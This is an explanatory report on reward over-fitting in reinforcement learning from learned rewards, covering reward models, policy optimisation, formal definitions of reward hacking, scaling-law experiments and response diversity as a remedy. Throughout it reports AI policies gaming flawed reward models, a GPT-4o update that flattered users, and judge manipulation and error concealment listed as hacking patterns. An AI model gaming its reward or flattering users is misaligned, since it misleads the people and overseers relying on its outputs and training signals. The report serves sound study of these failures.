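# Reward over-fitting in reinforcement learning from learned rewards, and response diversity as a remedy

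## Reward models and how policies are trained on them

Reward over-fitting is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a language model's scores from a learned scoring system keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 200 steps to write short stories that would score well with a network trained on readers' preferences. The network's scores for the stories kept rising, but the model's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate benchmark of writing quality, fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

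One proposed remedy for reward over-fitting is to keep the model's answers to the same prompt different from one another. Both the problem and the remedy arise from the standard procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides this procedure into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Next, they collect human judgements of pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to shift the first model, called the policy, towards answers with high predicted ratings. The reward model's output is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality that developers want but cannot observe directly during training.

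The procedure became popular because it works, within limits. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use rewards set by a program that checks the answer or runs tests. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference-based reward models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where no program can check quality and a written marking scheme covers only what its writers thought of.

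### From comparisons to scores

Judging which of two answers is better is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer, and that choice becomes one data point. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons of summaries.

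To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 0.73. A difference of 3 would give 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability given to each recorded choice. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose the Ramaphosa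 answer and 1.31 if they chose the Zuma answer.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the predictions, so a score of 12 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to that prompt. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

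The comparison data are also noisy. The people Stiennon and colleagues hired agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%. The basic formula assumes that everyone who supplies comparisons judges quality on the same scale. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between people can bias the learned scores.

### From scores to a different policy

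A policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time). Real policies spread probability over a vast number of responses, but the example below uses only three. Suppose a policy answers a request for a short story with a family drama (probability 0.5), a detective story (0.4) or a space adventure (0.1), and the reward model scores these 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

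The simplest way to use these scores is best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the user gets the space adventure unless all four draws miss it, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34. With n = 16, it rises to 0.81. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it still favors whatever the reward model over-values. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem that scored in the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses, even though the answer was wrong and ignored the required format.

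Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually by a policy gradient method. The algorithm samples responses, obtains their scores, and computes which small change to the parameters would make each response more likely. It moves the parameters in that direction if the response scored better than expected and in the opposite direction if it scored worse. The size of the move depends on the advantage, which is the score minus a baseline that represents the expected score. A baseline is needed because, as noted, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

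Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, trains an additional network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a group of four stories contains a drama that scores 1, two detective stories that score 2 each and a space adventure that scores 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the space adventure more likely and the drama less likely. PPO and GRPO also clip the update, which limits how much the policy gains from changing a token's probability by a large amount at once. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses in its experiments, and Baldo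 and colleagues used groups of 16.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in scores into a large advantage. If the four scores are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the best story receives an advantage of 1.73, which is more than the space adventure received for a lead of a full point. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the division because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards, and Baldo and colleagues also leave it out. If the responses in a group are identical, their scores are identical too, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can come close to this in practice, because late in training the responses in a group grow more alike and the reward model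 often gives them nearly the same score. GRPO therefore depends on some variety among the samples even when the reward does not include a term for diversity.

These updates do not use the true reward, so they reinforce a story that gains a point through an error in the reward model as strongly as one that gains a point by being better.

### Distance from the starting point, and spread

Developers usually restrain the policy by penalising its distance from the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response one takes the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities:

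KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Here π is the trained policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If training changes the probabilities of the three stories from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, the three terms are −0.18, 0.07 and 0.37, and the divergence is 0.26. The space adventure contributes the most because it was rare under the reference policy and training made it much more likely.

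Entropy measures how evenly a single policy spreads its probability, with no reference policy involved:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y).

For three possible responses, entropy ranges from 0, when the policy always gives the same one, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The starting policy, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.94.

The standard training objective is then the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that maximises this objective. Each response's probability is its reference probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1 the three products are 1.36, 2.96 and 2.01, and dividing by their sum gives the 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32 used above. The table also shows results for weaker penalties and for best-of-4.

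| Policy | Drama | Detective | Space | Mean score | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 2.28 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 2.10 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | <0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 2.93 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0 |

With a strong penalty the entropy rises slightly, because the reference policy was uneven and its rarest response scores highest. With a weak penalty the policy narrows to space adventures, which is desirable only if the score of 3 reflects true quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case where the scores are misleading. Three responses have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious component in the reward gives them proxy rewards of 0.62,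 0.48 and 0.64. The worst response, which is also the rarest, gains the most as the penalty shrinks.

A policy's KL divergence from its starting point can grow while its entropy stays the same. Swapping the probabilities of the drama and the space adventure, to give 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, would leave the entropy at 0.94 but move the policy by a KL divergence of 0.64. A policy can therefore drift a long way towards the responses that a reward model over-values without becoming less varied.

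The KL divergence equals a term that is large when the policy favours responses that were rare under the reference policy, minus the policy's entropy. Penalising the divergence therefore rewards both entropy and responses that were likely under the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which deters the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output, and, unlike an entropy bonus alone, it also keeps the policy near outputs like those the reward model was trained on.

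Best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses. The bound is 0.64 for 4 draws, 1.84 for 16 and less than 6 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and Lambert notes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, that algorithms such as PPO typically move much further from the reference policy. Comparing the two methods at the same number of samples or training steps can therefore be misleading.

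### Three things that can be diverse

Researchers recommend "diversity" against over-fitting in at least three places, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Preference data can be diverse. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, collected comparisons of summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy, the original human-written summaries and various baselines. This variety affects which kinds of response the reward model is trained on, and so where its scores are likely to be accurate, but the policy trained on those scores may still give the same answer to a prompt every time.

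Developers can also train several reward models and combine them into a reward ensemble. When the models disagree about a response, its score is probably unreliable, and developers can lower its reward during training. Lambert lists ensembles among the remedies for over-optimisation. They help only if the models make different mistakes. Even when disagreement is penalised, the policy's responses can still become as uniform as any other policy's, by converging on answers that the models agree on.

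The rest of this report is mainly about the variety of the policy's own responses. Li and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to name one website for buying a leather wallet, and sampled four answers. All four were "Amazon". After they trained the model with a diversity bonus, which raised the reward for good responses that differed from the others in their group, its four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with different reasons the second time.

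## What reward over-fitting means and how it is measured

A policy over-fits its reward when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers more often call this reward over-optimisation. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) treats a rise in average proxy reward and a drop in average true reward between two successive points in training as a sign of the falling case. Wahi also describes a stall in a production system, where new instructions that copied an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised a model's pass rate with that judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

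Over-fitting shows in how the two rewards change as optimisation continues. A large gap between them is not enough evidence alone, because a reward model that added 100 to every true reward would still rank all responses correctly, and a policy trained on it would improve.

### Two formal definitions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by two conditions. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward across the reference policy's behaviour, and the policy trained on the proxy must have a lower average true reward than the reference policy. The first condition excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, which would also produce a terrible policy. The second condition means that developers would have done better to skip the training. In one of the paper's experiments, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward,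 the reference policy scored 16.37 and a policy trained without any penalty scored 9.16.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead compare a policy with less optimised versions of itself. They consider methods with a setting, such as the n in best-of-n, where increasing the setting raises both the proxy reward and the KL divergence. In their definition, reward hacking occurs if the true reward is lower beyond some value of the setting, called the hacking threshold, than at that value, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

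The earlier example shows how the definitions differ. The reward model scores the drama 1, the detective story 2 and the space adventure 3. Suppose the space adventure's true reward is only 1 and the other two scores are correct. Under the reference policy, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.49, so the proxy meets Laidlaw and colleagues' first condition. The table shows the best policies for the standard objective as the KL penalty β shrinks.

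| Policy | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| β = 1.24 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.7 | 2.32 | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| β = 0.25 | 2.93 | 1.07 | 0.26 |

The true reward peaks at β = 1.24. At β = 0.7 the true reward has started to fall, so the policy is past the hacking threshold. But the policy is still better than the reference policy, so it is not hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. At β = 0.25 the policy is hacking under both definitions.

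The definitions can also conflict when the true reward is rising but the policy is still worse than the reference policy. This can happen in the last of the four courses that Khalaf and colleagues list for the true reward: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a recovery. The choice of definition therefore affects what a remedy has to achieve. A diversity method might keep a policy's true reward above the reference policy's without raising the highest true reward training can reach.

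An older definition, by Skalse and colleagues, applies to a pair of reward functions and needs no trained policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the pair is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the first reward but lower on the second. Under this strict definition, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, a proxy is unhackable only if it is a rescaled version of the true reward, which practically no learned reward is.

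### Three related failures

In this report, "reward over-fitting" refers to the policy's failure. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, call this "reward overoptimization". They use "reward overfitting" for a different problem, in which the reward model over-fits its training comparisons and its predictions for new comparisons can start to get worse after one pass through the data.

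Their example shows how one fault can lead to the other. Three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second options but only one between the first and third. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the third option wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the training loss is lowest when the third option's score is infinitely far above the first's, and a policy trained on these scores settles on the third option, whose true reward is 0.

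A reward model can also fit its data well and still be a poor target, as Liu and colleagues point out. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes ordinary over-fitting as a failure to generalise from one set of examples to another on the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy measures the wrong thing. Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore does not reliably show whether a reward model is a good target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason in writing before giving a score beat answer-only models on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained policies on the reward models.

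A policy can also exploit a hand-written reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a few autonomous cars in a traffic simulator to raise the average speed of all vehicles. The cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic flow freely but left everyone on the ramps stuck. Reward hacking is the usual name for all such behaviour, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into exploiting a flawed reward and exploiting bugs in the training environment. Reward over-fitting is the case where the flawed reward is a learned one. An engineer can fix a hand-written reward by reading the rule and adding the missing requirement, but nobody can find a reward model's errors by reading its parameters, and correcting them usually takes more preference data.

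Mode collapse, the narrowing of a policy to one or a few kinds of response, concerns only how the policy spreads its probability, so a policy that always gives the correct answer to a sum has collapsed without over-fitting. Over-fitting can also begin without collapse. In the table above, the policy at β = 0.7 is already losing true reward although its entropy is higher than the reference policy's. The two often appear together. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, in early versions of Anthropic's assistant, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure, and attributes this to over-optimising for harmlessness.

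### The gold-model experiment

Measuring over-fitting precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, because researchers have to rate many policies at many stages of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They defined its score, the gold reward, as the true reward.

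They had a policy write pairs of responses to the same prompts and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. To make scores comparable, they set the initial policy's average to zero. The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

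Gao and colleagues described the gold scores with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For small changes, doubling the size of a change to the policy roughly quadruples its KL divergence, so the square root behaves like an ordinary distance. The formulas are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where R is the gold score, and a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. A larger b means that the gains wear off sooner.

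The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance.

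The next table applies both formulas to illustrative values, with a = 1 in both cases, b = 0.2 for best-of-n and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence where the gold score is back to zero | 25 | 148 |

If the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n holds, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 draws. The gold score would already be 0.99 at 16 draws and would be 1.16 at 60,000. Most of the benefit comes early, and the decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With these numbers, a reinforcement learning run that continued to twice the peak distance would lose 39% of its peak score.

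The rise and fall is better established than the formulas for its exact shape. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores, they found a good fit, but a formula of the best-of-n type fitted about equally well.

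The horizontal axis can also be inaccurate, because Gao and colleagues treated an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, as its exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the true divergence can be far below this bound. With two equally likely responses, for instance, it never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly right when every response is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to include repeats. This is plausible for long answers, but less so for short answers with 60,000 draws.

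### What changed the curves

Over-fitting was less severe with larger proxy reward models. With the policy and the data fixed, the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all sizes, while b fell as the reward model grew. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak from 1.79 to 3.09 and more than double the distance at which it occurs.

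More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models barely beat chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since found a formula for the effect of the amount of data. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's report on reasoning reward models, so held-out loss may indicate robustness only among reward models of the same type.

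A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty bears most directly on diversity. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without the penalty. Adding it made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but did not change its gold score at any given KL divergence. The effect was like stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Since a KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, this is also early evidence that rewarding entropy in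 this form gains nothing over stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

### Limits of the gold model

A gold model is a simpler, measurable stand-in for the true reward. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their set-up leaves out the gap between labels and what people actually want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The human labels were wrong, so even a policy that satisfied them perfectly would have failed.

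The gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked a confused answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on the reward model that stood in for the true reward, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

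Such an experiment cannot detect mistakes that the gold and proxy models share. Gao and colleagues built both from the same family of language models and acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. The measured over-fitting is therefore likely smaller than the real amount.

The choice of labeller can hide over-fitting entirely. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), researchers trained policies on preferences from people, from a varied and deliberately noisy set of simulated raters, and from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. With human preferences, better optimisation of the proxy raised the policies' win rates up to a point and then lowered them. The noisy simulated raters reproduced this pattern, but the single GPT-4 labeller showed no over-fitting. It also rated best-of-n with 1,024 draws much higher than PPO, whereas human raters preferred PPO. Yet this labeller agreed with people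 more often than the noisy ones did. The researchers suspect that the difference arose because human labels are less consistent, and noisier labels produce a worse reward model. A human judgement differed from a majority vote about 35% of the time, against 10% for GPT-4. Noise cannot be the whole explanation for over-fitting, because Gao and colleagues found it using comparisons without noise. But an experiment that finds no over-fitting with clean synthetic labels is weak evidence about training on human ones.

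### Detecting over-fitting without a gold model

Outside such experiments, developers need a measure of quality that the policy was not trained on, which the training curves do not supply. *EvalStop* (2026) tested rules for halting RLHF runs on a shared computing platform. Halting runs when their training loss levelled off stopped only 38.3% of the over-optimised runs and also 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar stage in both. A rule based on a separate evaluation halted only 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it halted were over-optimised. The KL divergence is not a reliable sign of over-fitting either. Gao and colleagues note that it can grow through changes that affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

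The easiest independent measure is a second reward model. The Anthropic researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They trained policies on the first model's scores and used the second only for evaluation. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but the second model's scores later fell below the first's. This gap shows where the policy has exploited errors specific to one half of the data. It does not reveal errors that both models learned, so the researchers call the test inconclusive. A bias toward longer summaries is a likely example of a shared error. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A second model trained on similar comparisons could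 easily have the same bias.

Human ratings avoid that problem. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Quality improved at first and then declined, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. But human ratings are expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, rating a single model on 805 instructions cost $242, and a developer has to rate many versions of the policy to find where quality peaks.

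For tasks with checkable answers, accuracy can serve as the independent measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several reward models. As the number of draws increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward scores of the selected answers kept rising by construction. For open-ended writing, developers use a benchmark or another language model as judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector to decide when to stop training. GPT-4 judged the resulting models better than those trained with the same reward model and a KL penalty. This result depends on GPT-4's judgement, which may share some of the reward model's biases.

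An independent measure must not share the error that the policy is exploiting, but human approval sometimes does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse almost anything they said. According to Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the others during training. The new version did well on standard benchmarks, and users who tried it in a controlled comparison preferred it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt off", but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it.

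## How training finds and amplifies a reward model's errors

Reward over-fitting is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues applied their classification to reward models. Optimisation can select for noise in the measure (regressional Goodhart), push a feature beyond the range where it tracked quality (extremal Goodhart), or increase a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it (causal Goodhart). In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* now lists manipulating a judge and concealing errors among the typical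 patterns of reward hacking.

GRPO can add a problem that is not in this classification, by magnifying trivial differences in score.

### Selection on noise

Suppose that each response's proxy reward is its true reward plus an independent random error. A response with a very high proxy reward then probably has both a high true reward and a lucky error. If both parts follow normal distributions, the expected split depends only on their variances:

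gain in true reward = gain in proxy reward × V_true / (V_true + V_error).

When the true rewards and the proxy's errors have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. For example, in best-of-100 sampling, suppose the true rewards and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the proxy rewards have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen response has a proxy reward about 3.5 above average. Its true reward is only about 1.8 above average.

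A developer who looked only at the proxy would overestimate the improvement by a factor of two. Stronger selection would still keep raising the true reward, because half of the proxy's gain is real however many responses the developer draws. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise cannot explain why their gold scores fell. Either the errors had a different distribution or something else caused the fall.

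The distribution can make a large difference. Suppose the reward model is exact, except that it adds 100 points to a random 1 in 1,000 responses. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Draws | Proxy gain, normal errors | True gain, normal errors | True gain, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

A sample of 1,000 usually contains at least one response with the bonus, and best-of-n picks such a response even if it is mediocre. The average true reward therefore falls as n rises from 100 to 1,000. It stays at or above the reference policy's average because the errors are independent of quality, so a higher true reward never makes a response less likely to be selected. Optimisation can make a policy worse than it started only if the errors favour worse responses.

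A trained network gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors are not really random. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the error is a function of the response, which a policy can learn. Best-of-n finds responses that the network scores too high one at a time, while reinforcement learning can pick up the features that go with these errors and reproduce them for every prompt.

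### Extrapolation beyond the training data

Length is the standard example of such a feature. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained only on answers for which longer means better. The model learns that longer is always better, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any in the data.

The table below gives made-up numbers for this case. True quality rises with length up to 400 words and then falls. The training data cover only answers of 100 to 200 words, and the reward model has fitted a straight line to them.

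| Words | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 600 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 5.25 |

Between 100 and 200 words, the line is never off by more than about 0.03, so a test on held-out comparisons from the same data would show almost no error. Training a policy on this reward model improves the answers at first, even when they grow somewhat longer than 200 words. At 800 words, the answers are worse than the 100-word ones, but the proxy reward is still rising.

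Gao and colleagues think extrapolation is the main reason their gold scores fell, and they associate it with the constant b in their formulas. If they are right, larger reward models had a smaller b because their scores stayed more accurate on unfamiliar responses. They also calculate that if developers divided a distance d into k equal rounds and retrained the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds, the final gold score would rise by b·d·ln k. With the earlier illustrative values for reinforcement learning (a = 1, b = 0.4), four rounds would raise the score at d = 4.5 from 1.79 to about 4.3. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also implies that retraining would not reduce the effect of ordinary noise, which they associate with a.

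A reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by fixed weights to get the score, so a hidden state with large values can produce an extreme score. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary Bradley-Terry training makes the size of these hidden states vary too much, and they call this the main source of the reward model's failures on unseen inputs. They added a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, which restrains extreme scores. When they trained policies on the resulting reward models, responses on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark became 40% shorter and the win rate rose by 7%. Much of the extra length had apparently raised the reward without improving the answers.

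### Correlations without a causal link

A feature can also earn reward without improving answers, even within the range of the training data. For example, length can predict quality in any dataset because more informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.

Huang and colleagues report that in one of their training runs, the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, which received inflated scores, and the run collapsed. One plausible source of this correlation is comparisons in which people preferred a polite correction to a confident mistake. The preferred responses would have contained apologies even though people chose them for the correction.

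OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, because OpenAI had unknowingly given such metaphors high rewards when training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or roughly 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. A feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

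Baldo and colleagues observed another harmless-looking habit when they trained a model to reply as a clinical counsellor. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a second run, another language model periodically read samples of the policy's replies and wrote penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. "Okay" spread in that run too, until a penalty naming it took effect. By the end, the model trained with penalties scored lower on the reward model (0.92 against 1.00) but higher on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations (3.80 against 3.37).

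In cases like these, researchers discover the correlation only after the policy has exploited it, but Viswanathan and colleagues planted one deliberately. They trained reward models on pairs of responses. In most pairs, one response followed the user's instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". Policies trained on these reward models got better at following instructions at first and then got worse, and the decline was larger at 20%. One policy first answered a riddle with "a casino", later hedged once or twice, and by step 112 was putting "possibly" into sentence after sentence.

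A useless feature does not always lower quality, and an answer with one goblin in it can be as good as the same answer without it. The true reward falls when the feature crowds out something useful or is repeated so often that the repetition is itself a fault. Both seem to have happened to the hedging policy. The experiment also suggests why training finds such features even when most of the comparisons are about something else. Adding "possibly" raises the score on almost any prompt, while following instructions takes different work each time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly argues that surface features in general are easier to produce than better reasoning.

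### Amplification of trivial differences

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes all information about how large the score differences are. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of four images, scored by how well they match their prompt.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
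|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, wide group | 0.360 | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
| Scores, narrow group | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.368 | 0.369 |
| Advantages, both groups | −1.342 | −0.447 | +0.447 | +1.342 |

The gaps in the narrow group are a tenth as large and may be only noise, but its best image gets the same advantage as the wide group's best image.

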